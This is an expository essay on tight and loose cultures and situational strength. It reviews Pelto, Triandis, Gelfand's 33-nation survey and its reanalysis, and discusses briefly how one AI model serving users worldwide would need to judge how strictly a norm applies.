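# Tight and loose cultures: how the strength of social norms varies, and what that asks of a single AI model

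## Social norms and their strength

A social norm is an unwritten rule about behaviour that people in a group expect one another to follow. Norms govern how loudly to talk, when to laugh and what to wear to a wedding. Groups differ in which norms they hold, how much freedom those norms leave and what happens to someone who breaks one. A society is *tight* if it has many strong norms and tolerates little deviance, and *loose* if its norms are weak and it tolerates a lot. An anthropologist drew this contrast in the 1960s, and psychologists began to measure it across nations in the 2000s. It now matters in practice to anyone who builds one AI system for use in many countries.

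Two towns can share a social norm but differ in how much it matters to them. People in both might think it wrong to swear in a library. In one town, when a reader curses at a jammed printer, someone at the next table raises an eyebrow and nothing more happens. In the other, the librarian asks him to leave, and people who heard him think less of him for weeks.

### What a norm is and what makes it strong

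Researchers often study norms by describing a scenario, meaning one behaviour in one situation, and asking people to rate its appropriateness, which is how acceptable people in a group judge the behaviour to be in that situation. Swearing has no rating on its own, but swearing in a library has a low one, and swearing alone in one's bedroom presumably has a higher one. Because people answer on a scale, the ratings show how strongly they approve or disapprove. Suppose people in the two towns rate the library scenario from 0 (entirely inappropriate) to 5 (entirely appropriate), and the averages are 2.0 and 0.5. Both averages are below the midpoint of 2.5, so the towns agree on what the norm forbids. The 1.5-point gap reflects a difference in how bad they think the breach is.

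Such ratings measure what people approve of, which can differ from what they do. Many people look at their phones during dinner even though they consider it rude. But everyone in an office may drink coffee at ten and not mind if a colleague has none, because a habit becomes a norm only when people expect it of one another. An observer who only counted behaviours would wrongly conclude that the office has a norm about coffee and that there is no norm against phones at dinner.

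A sanction is a negative response to a breach of a norm, from a frown to exclusion or legal punishment. In *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024) described several breaches to people in 43 countries, including listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Respondents rated each breach, then rated how appropriate it would be for another person to confront the offender, shun him, gossip about him, punish him physically or do nothing. The second ratings measure metanorms, which are norms about how people should respond when someone breaks a norm. A metanorm can discourage a sanction. Mourners may find the headphones appalling but think making a scene would be worse, so they say nothing to the offender at the time and gossip about him later.

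Approval and enforcement can also change separately over time. Andrighetto and colleagues ran their survey in 2019 and again between March and July 2020, after COVID-19 had spread. Between the two rounds, norms about when to wash hands grew stronger, but people punished norm-breakers slightly less often. This small decline may be weak evidence about people's willingness to punish, since those who stay at home meet fewer norm-breakers. It is still a good reason to ask about approval and enforcement separately.

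Norm strength is the general term for how far norms narrow what people may do and how surely a breach is sanctioned. This two-part definition follows Gelfand, Nishii and Raver, the psychologists who revived the subject. Their paper *On the Nature and Importance of Cultural Tightness-Looseness* (2006) separates how clear and pervasive a society's norms are from how much deviance its members tolerate. Their theory treats both as components of a single dimension, and the two plausibly support each other, since people can hardly punish the breach of a rule that nobody could state. In small groups, however, one can be strong while the other is weak. An office may have a detailed dress code that no manager has ever enforced, and a group of friends may have hardly any rules but permanently drop someone who breaks a confidence.

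The strength of a norm is also separate from its content. Men take their hats off in many churches and cover their heads in Orthodox synagogues, and these opposite norms may be equally strong. In the library case, people share a norm that is stronger in some places than in others, and national surveys suggest that this pattern is common. Gelfand (2012) reports that people across 33 nations largely agreed on which everyday situations leave the least freedom, such as job interviews, funerals and libraries, and which leave the most, such as parties, public parks and one's own bedroom. But situations were generally stronger in tight nations than in loose ones, meaning that they led people to act more alike, whatever their personalities. Pakistan was among the tightest of those nations and Ukraine among the loosest, so a Pakistani and a Ukrainian could agree that a library leaves less freedom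 than a party and still disagree about how much freedom either one leaves.

### Where the tight–loose distinction comes from

The anthropologist Pertti Pelto introduced the contrast in 1968, in an article that compared 21 traditional societies. He described tight societies as formal and disciplined, with clearly defined norms and severe sanctions for deviance. Loose societies were less formal, had ill-defined norms and tolerated a good deal of deviant behaviour. He placed the Hutterites, a communal Anabaptist people of North America, and the Israeli kibbutzim among the tightest. The loosest included the !Kung of southern Africa, the Cubeo of the Amazon and the Skolt Lapps (now usually called the Skolt Sámi) of northern Finland. He also applied the idea to larger societies, giving the Japanese as an example of a tight people and the Thais as a loose one.

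Pelto rated each society on features of its organisation, rather than asking people how they would react to a breach of a norm. Gelfand lists political control, corporate ownership, theocracy and the legitimate use of force among these features. The scale had twelve items, from the presence of a recognised political authority at the loose end to theocracy at the tight end. Pelto arranged them as a Guttman scale, in which a society that has one trait will normally have all the lower ones as well. The more traits a society had, and the higher they were on the scale, the tighter its score.

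Pelto's ranking was a sensible way to compare peoples whom no survey had reached, but it measures institutions and infers norms from them. A society might have a chief, common property and priests in power, and still tolerate bad language. The inference may well hold on average, but testing it would require a separate measure of people's reactions, which the ranking does not include. The scale is also of little use for modern states, because nearly all of them have the recognised authorities and police forces that counted towards tightness among subsistence societies.

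The sociologist E. D. Boldt raised a related objection in 1978. He argued that how many roles a society has is separate from whether it fixes the expectations attached to each role or leaves people to work them out. Earlier writers had confused the two, so that "tight" sometimes meant little more than "complex". Boldt used the word only for how binding the expectations were. Gelfand and colleagues recount that, on this definition, he and his co-workers found that agricultural societies had clearly defined roles with little room for improvisation, whereas roles in hunting and fishing societies were vague enough for people to follow their own preferences. This is close to the modern meaning, in which a society is tight if it gives people little latitude.

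Pelto placed the kibbutzim among the tightest communities he studied. When Gelfand and her co-workers surveyed 33 nations decades later, Israel came out among the loosest. Both findings can be right, because a kibbutz is a small community whose members share work and property, while a nation contains many other settings. Researchers therefore always need to specify which group they are calling "tight", and a large group's score may mislead about the smaller groups within it.

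Research on tightness largely stopped after a burst of work in the 1960s and 1970s, until the cross-cultural psychologist Harry Triandis returned to it in 1989. *The Self and Social Behavior in Differing Cultural Contexts* was mainly about how people think about themselves, and distinguished private, public and collective aspects of the self. It treated tightness as one of the features of a culture that affect which aspect is most prominent. Triandis also proposed that cultural homogeneity results in tightness. The reasoning is probably that when nearly everyone grew up with the same rules, a person who breaks one can't plead ignorance, and bystanders who object can count on each other's support. Among people from many backgrounds, an odd act may simply be someone else's custom, so it is safer to let it pass.

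Triandis's more lasting claim was that tightness differs from collectivism, the degree to which people feel strong ties to their in-groups. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to put the group ahead of the individual. As Gelfand summarises his account, collectivism goes with a concern for harmony within one's own group, such as the family, while tightness goes with compliance with the expectations of society at large. Someone could be devoted to his relatives but not care what strangers on the bus think of him. Gelfand describes Brazil as collectivistic and loose, Japan as collectivistic and tight, the United States as individualistic and loose, and Germany as individualistic and tight.

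Evidence that tightness and collectivism are separate came from a 2000 study by Sandra Carpenter, which drew on ethnographies of 16 traditional societies. Gelfand and colleagues report that she found a correlation of .44 between the two, which means the measures shared about a fifth of their variance. This supports Triandis, but less firmly than it first appears to, because with only 16 societies a conventional 95 per cent interval around the correlation runs from about zero to nearly .8. Carpenter's result makes it unlikely that tightness and collectivism are the same thing, but leaves the strength of the relationship between them uncertain.

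When Gelfand, Nishii and Raver took up the subject in 2006, researchers usually explained cultural differences by values, the general principles that guide a person's life across situations. Gelfand and her colleagues objected that some studies had found that values helped explain differences in behaviour, while others had found that they did not. They also objected that values sit inside the individual, so an account based on values alone leaves out pressure from other people. In a library, a reader who has no objection to swearing may keep quiet because he knows that everyone around him would object, so the norm would predict his silence when his values would not.

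Their article presented a theory with propositions to test. Gelfand and colleagues acknowledged that measures for modern societies had yet to be developed, and they explained why existing scores would not do as substitutes. Geert Hofstede's index of uncertainty avoidance, for example, reflects how much stress people in a society feel about an unknown future. Singapore had the lowest score of all, although they expected it to be a tight society. They suggest that people have less to be uncertain about where norms are many and clear. The 33-nation survey, which Gelfand and a large international group published in 2011, supplied the missing measure, and most later research on the subject starts from it.

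Gelfand and her colleagues have said from the beginning that tightness varies within a society, across regions, ethnic groups, organisations and areas of life. Gelfand conjectures that any domain especially important to a country may become tight even if the country is loose overall, and she offers individual rights in the United States as a possible example. If she is right, someone who knew only that Americans are relatively loose would misjudge them on the matters they care about most.

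### Two judgements for one model

People who move between tight and loose cultures have to learn this by experience, and Gelfand expects trouble in both directions. Those who go from a loose culture to a tight one are likely to feel strained by closer monitoring and more certain sanctions. Those who go the other way may feel lost because nobody tells them what is expected. Both at least know they have crossed a border and can watch the faces of the people around them.

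The task is harder for an AI model, which may answer a student in Karachi, a bus driver in Odesa and a nurse in São Paulo within the same minute, often without knowing where any of them is. Suppose each of them writes that they lost their temper and swore in a library yesterday, and asks whether they should go back and apologise. A model that has learned only the content of the norm will correctly tell all three that people should not swear in libraries, but that does not settle whether they should apologise. If the model treats the lapse as trivial where people take it seriously, the user may lose standing that an apology would have saved. If it treats the lapse as serious where hardly anyone noticed, the user makes an awkward trip for nothing. A model that makes this second mistake with millions of people pushes them all to be stricter than their neighbours expect.

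So the model has to judge what the norm is and how strictly it applies to this behaviour in this setting, among these people.

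## Strong and weak situations

How strictly people apply norms depends on the setting, even within one town. At an afternoon lecture, nearly all the students sit down, face the front and keep quiet. At a party that evening, some of the same students dance, some argue in the kitchen and some go home at nine. Psychologists call this difference *situational strength*, with the lecture being a strong situation and the party a weak one.

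### Mischel's hypothesis

The idea grew out of a dispute about personality. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that researchers who explained behaviour by traits, such as conscientiousness, paid too little attention to the situations people were in. By 1977 he was asking when situations matter most and when personality does. He answered that personality has little effect on behaviour in strong situations and more in weak ones.

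*Dissecting Situational Strength* (Dalal, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) lists four conditions that make a situation strong on Mischel's account. People must notice the cues and all read them the same way, know which behaviour is appropriate, have the skills to carry it out, and have enough incentive to do so. A red traffic light meets all four conditions because drivers see it and know it means stop, know how to brake, and want to avoid a crash or a fine. A yellow light is weaker because drivers disagree about how to respond, so cautious drivers stop and daring ones speed up.

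The condition about skills is easy to overlook. Beginners at a formal dance may know exactly which steps the other guests expect and badly want to get them right, but they still move in very different ways.

Mischel's example of an even weaker situation than the yellow light was the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up a story about a picture. As Cooper and Withey (2009) recount in *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, the story depends more on the storyteller than on the picture. They also set out the reasoning behind the hypothesis, which is that when everyone expects the same thing, people differ less in what they do, and this leaves less difference for personality to explain.

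### Rating every behaviour in every situation

To test this, a researcher needs to know which situations are strong before looking at how people behave in them. Otherwise "strong" would just mean that people acted alike in a situation, and the first half of the hypothesis would be true by definition.

In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, Price and Bouffard (1974) asked 52 undergraduates to rate how appropriate each of 15 behaviours would be in each of 15 situations, for a total of 225 scenarios. The results form a grid with a row for each situation and a column for each behaviour, and each cell holds the average rating for that pair.

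The mean of a row shows how much a situation permits. If the mean is low, people find few of the behaviours appropriate there, and the situation has high *situational constraint*. The mean of a column shows how widely people accept a behaviour. Talking presumably has a high mean and fighting a low one. Some behaviours suit a particular situation better or worse than you would expect from these means, so Price and Bouffard also looked at this fit, which statisticians call an interaction.

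A small grid of invented ratings shows how the calculation works. The ratings use the same 0-to-5 scale as the library example, and constraint is 5 minus the row mean, so a higher score means less freedom.

| Situation | Talking | Eating | Laughing | Reading a newspaper | Row mean | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema, during a comedy | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Job interview | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
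| Public park | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| Column mean | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The cinema and the job interview have the same constraint score but forbid different things, such as talking in the cinema and eating popcorn in the interview. From the scores alone, someone could tell that both places call for more care than the park, but not what to be careful about.

The fit is the actual rating minus the rating we would expect if situations and behaviours had only their separate effects. That expected rating is the row mean plus the column mean minus the overall mean. For talking in the interview, it is 2.25 + 3 − 3 = 2.25. The actual rating is 5, so the fit is +2.75. For talking in the cinema, the expected rating is also 2.25, but the actual rating is 0, so the fit is −2.25.

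The scores also depend on the list of behaviours. If a researcher dropped eating from this grid, the cinema's mean would fall to 1.33 and the interview's would rise to 3, so the cinema would look far more constraining than the interview. Constraint scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same list, and even then they depend on which behaviours someone chose to include.

In the real grid, behaviours, situations and the fit between them each accounted for a substantial share of the variation in the ratings. The share due to fit matters most to anyone judging a single act, because relying only on how strict the place is and how acceptable the act usually is will often give the wrong answer. In *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, Price (1974) sorted situations into four groups according to which behaviours people approved of in them, and behaviours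 into four groups according to the situations in which people approved of them. He found some order in the fit, with some groups of behaviour appropriate only in particular groups of situations.

Fifty-two undergraduates are a narrow sample. Price and Bouffard's second study, with 42 new participants and different methods of measurement, gave initial support to the idea that the scores capture real features of behaviours and situations. The evidence that the scores are stable is stronger. About three decades later, the 33-nation survey used an adapted version of the grid, and its American constraint scores correlated .92 with those from 1974.

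But constraint and strength can differ, because the grid records what people would accept, while strength concerns what they do. Spectators at a football match may shout, eat, argue or sit quietly, so the constraint is low, yet nearly all the home fans jump up when their side scores. The ratings also don't distinguish what a situation permits from what it requires. Talking in the interview and laughing in the park both get a 5, although only the talking is required.

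### Four ways for a situation to be strong

Other researchers measured strength by whatever feature of a situation was available, such as how much autonomy a job allowed, how much feedback a team received, or how far office politics had made it unclear what conduct was acceptable. Meyer, Dalal and Hermida (2010), in *A Review and Synthesis of Situational Strength in the Organizational Sciences*, sorted these measures into four facets.

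*Clarity* is the extent to which cues about what to do are available and easy to understand. *Consistency* is how much those cues agree with one another. *Constraints* are limits that outside forces, such as rules and supervisors, place on a person's freedom to decide. *Consequences* are how much a person's decisions matter to anyone affected. The constraints facet has nearly the same name as Price and Bouffard's score, but it covers any outside limit on a person's freedom, whereas their score comes only from ratings of how appropriate listed behaviours are.

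A job can be high on one facet and low on another. A call-centre worker reading from a script has little freedom, though a slip will rarely hurt anyone. A surgeon who meets something unexpected during an operation may have a great deal of freedom, and the patient's life may depend on how she uses it. An employee with two managers may get clear instructions from each and still not know what to do, because the instructions conflict.

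Unfamiliar ceremonies are harder to classify. Suppose a visitor attends a sacred rite where the hosts forbid most behaviour and will throw out anyone who gives offence, but nobody has told him the rules. Constraints and consequences are high, and clarity is low. If he copies the person next to him, he will act like everyone else. If he can't see anyone to copy, a timid visitor will probably stand still and a confident one will guess. So a severe penalty makes people act alike only if they can work out how to avoid it. The hosts have attended since childhood and know the rules, so the ceremony is a stronger situation for them than for him.

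The facets also cover sources of situational strength other than social norms. Dalal and colleagues give the example of people who handle explosives, who will be careful whether or not they are careful by nature, because a mistake could kill someone. They would be careful even if none of their colleagues minded carelessness. An observer who saw everyone acting alike therefore could not conclude that a strong norm was responsible.

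Dalal and colleagues turned the four facets into a questionnaire about work, with seven statements for each facet, and gave it to 588 full-time workers. Clarity and consistency were closely correlated (.74), so jobs with clear but conflicting instructions seem to be fairly unusual. Clarity and constraints were almost uncorrelated (.05), so knowing that a job comes with clear instructions barely helps predict how much freedom it leaves.

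People also welcome some facets more than others. In a survey of 580 employees, Dalal and colleagues found that people wanted more clarity and consistency than constraints and consequences. This is probably because most people like to know what their colleagues expect, even if they don't want those expectations to be demanding.

Dalal and colleagues recommend combining the facets into one overall score to predict behaviour, since one facet can strengthen a situation while another weakens it. They recommend keeping the facets separate to understand why people behave as they do, because an overall score can hide differences between situations. The visitor at the ceremony faces high constraints and consequences but low clarity, which could average out to the same score as an ordinary office job, even though the two situations have very little else in common.

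### Does personality matter less in strong situations?

By 2009 many psychologists took it for granted that personality affects behavior less in strong situations. Cooper and Withey traced this claim to its origins, examined the evidence and objected that it had little direct support. The traffic light example may be part of the reason, because it is so convincing that testing the claim seems unnecessary. Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018) think many studies support the general idea, but suspect that its intuitive appeal discouraged researchers from studying situational strength in its own right.

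The most direct reply to the critique was a comparison of occupations that Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio published the same year. Dalal and colleagues report that conscientiousness had a correlation of .09 with job performance in the occupations with the strongest situations, such as subway drivers and nuclear technicians, and .24 in those with the weakest, such as curators and poets. Conscientiousness therefore accounted for just under 1 per cent of the variation in performance in the first group and just under 6 per cent in the second. An earlier review had found a correlation of .13, but it put all occupations together and so could not show this difference.

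Mischel predicted this pattern, but situational strength isn't the only possible explanation. Employers presumably turn away careless applicants for jobs in nuclear plants. If everyone hired is conscientious, the correlation will be low even if the work leaves plenty of room for personality, because the workers hardly differ in the trait. The figures of .09 and .24 are not statistically corrected, so this could account for some of the gap. But studies of autonomy, using several methods, found almost no link between conscientiousness and performance in jobs with little autonomy and a positive link in jobs with a lot, which makes it less likely that hiring explains the whole gap.

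"Personality matters less" can mean that personality makes a smaller difference to behavior or that it predicts behavior less accurately, and the first can be true without the second. Suppose that arrival times at a casual lunch have a standard deviation of 8 minutes, and that punctuality correlates .5 with conscientiousness. Someone one standard deviation above average in conscientiousness will arrive 4 minutes earlier than average (.5 × 8). At a job interview people take more care, and the standard deviation falls to 2 minutes. If the correlation is still .5, the same person will arrive only 1 minute earlier than average. The difference is a quarter of what it was at lunch, but conscientiousness predicts who will be early just as well.

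The correlation between conscientiousness and lateness falls only if the interview reduces the effect of conscientiousness more than it reduces the effect of other causes. This may well happen. If every candidate leaves home early, most of the remaining lateness will be due to cancelled trains. But evidence that people act more alike in strong situations does not establish that the correlation falls. *Situation Strength as a Basis for Interactions in Psychological Models* uses the term "restricted variance interaction" for effects that arise because a situation limits how much behaviour can vary.

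There is now good evidence that people act more alike in strong situations, at least in one kind of experiment. Li, Balliet and colleagues (2024) thought earlier work had left this question open. In *Revisiting situational strength*, they pooled 301 results, covering 25,670 people, from experiments on social dilemmas, in which each person does best by being selfish but the group does best if everyone cooperates. Cooperation varied less in strong situations than in weak ones. They also had people rate the strength of 138 experimental conditions, and behaviour varied less in the conditions rated stronger. Because they registered their plan in advance, they probably didn't choose the analysis to suit the result. But social dilemmas are tidy games with a single measure of behaviour, and the researchers tested how much people's behaviour varied, not how well personality predicted it.

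The test by Dalal and colleagues did include personality, and its results were mixed. Their 588 workers reported how conscientious and agreeable they were, how strong a situation their job was, how often they voluntarily helped their organisation, and how often they harmed it, for example by leaking confidential information. As the hypothesis predicted, personality was more weakly linked to helpful behaviour in strong situations. This was true in all ten analyses, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. Conscientious and agreeable workers reported doing less harm than others, but contrary to the hypothesis, this gap was wider in strong situations in all ten analyses.

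The reversal is unlikely to be noise. Adding the interaction between conscientiousness and overall situational strength explained another 5.4 per cent of the variation in harmful behaviour, but only another 1 per cent for helpful behaviour. Dalal and colleagues suggest that one cause may be reactance, people's tendency to resist when they feel someone is taking away their freedom. If so, a rigid workplace would make careless employees resentful, while conscientious employees would hardly notice the rules.

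Another possible explanation is that some respondents gave high answers to everything, which could distort the results for both kinds of behaviour. All the answers were self-reports, and people who said they helped more also said they did slightly more harm, with a correlation of .17.

Klein, Thielmann and colleagues, in *On the robustness of the association between Honesty-Humility and dishonest behavior*, measured behaviour directly in two cheating experiments, with 322 and 552 participants. People who scored high on Honesty-Humility, a trait that covers sincerity and lack of greed, cheated less, and this difference did not depend on how much participants valued the incentive. If higher stakes were enough to make a situation strong, the difference should have been smaller among those who valued it more. But the study was not designed to test situational strength, and a bigger reward for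 cheating raises the stakes without making it clearer what people should do.

Ranran Li, who led the work on social dilemmas, later found a case in which strong situations seem to have the opposite effect. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Unlocking Personality*, Li studied dishonesty for money and distinguished a situation's strength from the opportunities it gives people to express a trait. Strong situations that also gave people a good opportunity to be dishonest could increase the differences between them. For example, given a large sum of money and an obvious way to cheat, honest people might leave the money alone and greedy people might take it, whereas hardly anyone would bother to cheat for a trivial sum.

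Mischel's hypothesis therefore holds better for some behaviours than others. People do seem to cooperate more uniformly in strong situations, and conscientiousness probably predicts job performance less well in strong occupations. But when a situation tempts people to break a rule, or when they resent the rule, personality may matter just as much or more. For example, strict rules in a library may quieten most readers but provoke the few who hate being told what to do.

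## Tightness and looseness in 33 nations

If situations within one town differ in strength, the everyday situations of whole countries may differ too. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), by Gelfand and 44 co-authors, tested this idea and produced the first tightness scores for modern nations. The team asked people about norms in their country in general, then asked them to rate particular behaviours in particular places. The paper's main result is that nations whose people describe them as tight also allow less freedom in everyday situations. A later reanalysis has cast doubt on that result.

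### How the survey worked

The team surveyed 6,823 people between 2000 and 2003, before smartphones were widespread. Each national sample had about 200 people. Roughly half were students, most of whom took part for course credit. The rest were adults whom local researchers recruited in public waiting areas or adult education classes. The average age was 30, and nearly three quarters of respondents called themselves middle class. In most countries, all respondents came from a single city, such as Hyderabad in Pakistan, Odesa in Ukraine or Bergen in Norway. The 33 "nations" include both Hong Kong and mainland China, and separate samples from the former East and West Germany.

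To measure tightness, the team asked people to rate their agreement with six statements about their country, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One was "People in this country almost always comply with social norms." Four others were that there are many norms, that expectations are very clear, that people agree on what is appropriate, and that others will strongly disapprove of someone who behaves badly. The sixth was that people have a great deal of freedom to decide how to behave, and agreeing with it counted towards looseness.

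All six statements are about the country rather than the respondent, so a student who often breaks rules may still report accurately that his neighbours follow them.

The second measure was a version of Price and Bouffard's grid of behaviours and situations. To find behaviours and situations that made sense everywhere, the team had six people keep a diary for a day, then put 34 behaviours and 35 situations to focus groups in every nation. They left out behaviours that were physically impossible in some settings, such as running on a bus. The final grid had 12 behaviours, including arguing, flirting, singing and bargaining, and 15 situations, including a bank, a funeral, a lift and a party. Respondents rated all 180 combinations from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). The team then averaged the constraint scores of the 15 situations to give each nation a single score.

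As a check on the grid, respondents also rated the 15 situations directly. Some rated how freely people can behave in each one, and others rated how clear its rules are, whether it demands certain behaviours, or whether people have to watch what they do. These ratings correlated at .74 with the constraint scores, so the grid does seem to capture how restrictive people find these situations.

### The scores

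People in some countries tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, or to choose the ends of the scale. To correct for such habits, the team compared each answer with the same person's average answer to the whole survey. They then multiplied the national averages by 10. Pakistan's score of 12.3 therefore means that Pakistani respondents rated the tightness statements 1.23 points above their own average answer. Some of the scores were:

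| Nation | Where respondents lived | Students | Tightness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Hyderabad | 53% | 12.3 |
| Malaysia | Bandar Baru Bangi | 45% | 11.8 |
| India | Four cities | 52% | 11.0 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 49% | 10.4 |
| Norway | Bergen | 46% | 9.5 |
| Japan | Tokyo and Osaka | 49% | 8.6 |
| United Kingdom | Brighton | 51% | 6.9 |
| United States | Washington, DC, Maryland and Virginia | 48% | 5.1 |
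| Brazil | São Paulo | 40% | 3.5 |
| Estonia | Tartu | 52% | 2.6 |
| Ukraine | Odesa | 45% | 1.6 |

The average score was 6.5. South Asian nations were generally the tightest and eastern European ones the loosest, though the East German sample scored 7.5, a point above the West German one. Ukraine, the loosest nation, and Pakistan, the tightest, differed by only about 1.1 points on the original six-point scale.

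Norway's score is 0.9 points above Japan's, which surprises most people because Japan is a standard example of a tight culture. The order of the two means little, though. Judging from the spread of answers within nations, a typical national score has a standard error of about 0.5, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. But chance could hardly explain why the Norwegians, surveyed in Bergen, rated their country 4.4 points tighter than the Americans rated theirs.

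The scores also help test Triandis's claim that tightness differs from collectivism. Tightness correlated at −.47 with Hofstede's individualism index across 30 nations, a correlation about as strong as the link Carpenter found in traditional societies. It had almost no relation to national wealth (.05), whereas collectivism is closely related to wealth. It was also not significantly related to uncertainty avoidance, the index that Gelfand and her colleagues had refused to use as a substitute for tightness five years earlier.

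### Are everyday situations more constrained in tight nations?

Tightness and constraint had a correlation of .55 across the 33 nations, so tightness accounted for about 30 per cent (.55 squared) of the variation in national constraint. If this link between a general impression and particular judgements holds, someone who knows that a country is tight can expect its people to be somewhat stricter about singing on the pavement or eating in a bank.

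The correlation was positive, but in the original printing the sentence explaining it had "tight" and "loose" swapped, and so placed the higher constraint in loose nations. *Science* published a correction later in 2011 that fixed the wording.

The way the team adjusted the answers raises a more serious problem. The 180 ratings in the grid made up most of the questionnaire, so they largely determined each person's average answer. Someone who rated many behaviours as inappropriate had a low average, which made any given answer about tightness look high by comparison.

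Suppose the grid makes up three quarters of a questionnaire, and two people both average 4 on the tightness statements and on everything else outside the grid. The more relaxed person averages 3.6 in the grid and the stricter one averages 3.2, so their overall averages are 3.7 and 3.4. After the adjustment, the relaxed person's tightness score is 3 (4 − 3.7, times 10) and the strict person's is 6, although both averaged the same on the tightness statements. The strict person also gets the higher constraint score. If whole nations differ like this, tightness and constraint will be correlated even if answers to the six statements are unrelated to the ratings in the grid.

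The preprint *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences* reanalyzed the raw data from the 2011 study without the adjustment. Across 32 societies, the correlation fell from .55 to .05. This is hard to reconcile with the original supplement, where Gelfand and her co-authors report that omitting the adjustment did not substantially change their results. The preprint also reports a correlation of only .10 in newer data from 83 societies.

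The unadjusted figure also has a weakness. Agreement with five of the six tightness statements counts as tightness, while high numbers in the grid count as permissiveness. A country where people choose high numbers out of habit will therefore look tight on the scale and permissive in the grid, which could hide a real link between the two. So the correlation is probably too high with the adjustment and may be too low without it. A fairer test would estimate people's answering habits from questions that belong to neither measure.

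Until someone does this, the figure of 30 per cent is a poor basis for predicting how strictly people in a tight country will judge a particular act, such as eating a sandwich in a bank. The scores may still describe how people see their country.

### Caution, self-control and the larger theory

Gelfand and her co-authors expected people to adapt to the situations they live in. Someone who faces frequent disapproval for small mistakes has reason to think before acting, hold back impulses and notice what each setting calls for. The team therefore asked respondents about themselves as well as their country, and measured how cautious and dutiful they were, how well they controlled their impulses, how much they liked order and routine, and how easily they could adjust their behaviour to a situation. Psychologists call this last ability self-monitoring.

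People in nations with more constrained situations scored higher on all five traits. The link was strongest for caution and weakest, though still clear, for self-monitoring. Because the same people rated the situations and described themselves, a respondent's severe mood might have affected both sets of answers and created a false link. To rule this out, the team randomly split each national sample, measured constraint in one half and the traits in the other, and got the same results.

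Splitting the samples removes the effect of an individual's mood, but not of an answering habit that a whole nation shares. It also doesn't fix the problem with the adjustment. The team compared the trait answers with each person's overall average too, so a nation that rated the grid harshly would tend to score higher on every trait, as well as on constraint. The theory predicts the uniform pattern across five traits, but the scoring would produce much the same pattern. People in a place that values propriety may also be more likely to say they behave properly, regardless of how they behave.

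The team then combined the findings into a single model, in which threats such as disease and territorial conflict, along with institutions such as autocratic government, make a nation tighter. Tightness makes everyday situations more constraining, and people who live with those constraints become more cautious and self-controlled. For example, a country with a history of epidemics might develop strict hygiene rules, people might apply them in restaurants and on buses, and children who grow up there might learn to pause before touching anything.

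The model fitted the data well, and every link ran in the predicted direction. But a good fit shows only that the correlations are compatible with this order of events. They may be equally compatible with another order, in which cautious people prefer restrictive settings and vote for stricter governments. Gelfand and her co-authors acknowledge this and think the influences probably run both ways. The link from tightness to constraint also nearly vanished in the reanalysis, and without it, general tightness can't explain people's caution in the way the model proposes.

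### Who answered, and what they meant

The survey sampled students and middle-class city dwellers, who cannot represent a whole nation. The Pakistani sample was 190 people in Hyderabad, and villagers elsewhere in the country might describe its norms differently. Gelfand and her co-authors concede that the samples were unrepresentative, but point out that different kinds of respondents ranked the nations in much the same way. Tightness scores from students correlated .83 with those from working adults, and scores from men correlated .84 with those from women.

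This is a good reply to the worry about students, and newer evidence supports it. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared students with full samples in 54 societies. For the average scenario, the two sets of national ratings correlated .98. Some of this agreement is automatic, because students made up most of the full samples. The ratings also concerned everyday behaviour rather than tightness. Neither comparison includes many people from villages, and students and office workers in the same city may share a view of the country that farmers do not.

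People were also reporting on their own nation, so they may have repeated its reputation or judged it by a standard that foreigners don't share. A Norwegian who says that people nearly always comply may be thinking of queues and bus fares, while an Indian who hesitates over the same statement may be thinking of marriage and family duty. The team offered two kinds of reply to this worry.

One was that people from the same country agreed with each other. An index of agreement, on which 0 means that people answered at random and 1 that they answered identically, averaged .85. This figure makes agreement look closer than it was, because the index rises with the number of questions. For six questions, .85 is compatible with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on each six-point item, so two people from the same city could easily differ by a point or two. People can also agree on a reputation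 that is false.

The other reply was to compare the scores with evidence from outside the survey. The scores correlated .61 with Triandis's expert ratings. Public clocks were more accurate in tighter nations, and fewer people wrote with their left hand, although the handedness data came from only 11 nations. The World Values Survey, which uses representative samples, had asked people how justifiable acts such as dodging a fare, cheating on taxes, divorce and suicide were. People in tighter nations found them less justifiable (a correlation of −.48 with tightness), and their answers varied less.

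The findings on clocks and left-handed writers are hard to dismiss as people flattering their own nations. The moral judgements are weaker evidence than they look, because harsh ratings in the grid raised a nation's tightness score. The score would therefore tend to correlate with harsh judgements elsewhere even if the six statements measured nothing.

The statements might also mean different things in different places. To check, the team used factor analysis, which finds questions that people tend to answer alike, and compared the pattern in each nation with the pattern for all of them together. An index of similarity passed the usual threshold of .90 in 32 of the 33 samples and was .87 in Brazil, so answers to the statements were related in roughly the same way everywhere. But this does not establish that people judged by the same standard, because respondents in two countries could link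 disapproval with compliance in the same way, yet need very different amounts of disapproval before they called it strong.

The statement about freedom was only weakly connected to the others from the start. In the 2011 data, its loading at the national level was .26, while all the rest had .68 or more. In *Validation of the Chinese Cultural Tightness–Looseness Scale and General Tightness–Looseness Scale*, Leng, Ma and colleagues (2023) examined answers from 2,388 Chinese teenagers and adults. People who saw China as tight by the other statements were, if anything, more likely to say that its people have a great deal of freedom. The researchers dropped that statement and the one about there being many norms, which fitted the others poorly, and kept the remaining four.

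The wording may be partly the cause. Respondents hurrying through a list can miss that one statement is worded in the opposite direction, and Gelfand and her co-authors used only one such statement because they knew of this problem. But respondents may also mean what they say, since someone can think that the rules are clear, that everyone keeps them, and that they leave plenty of room for an enjoyable life.

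Of the six statements, only the one about freedom directly concerns how much norms restrict what people may do. Without it, the scale mostly measures whether norms are clear, agreed and enforced. A country where people strictly enforce a few clear rules could score as high as one where rules cover nearly everything. That would make it less surprising that the unadjusted tightness answers were so weakly related to constraint in the grid.

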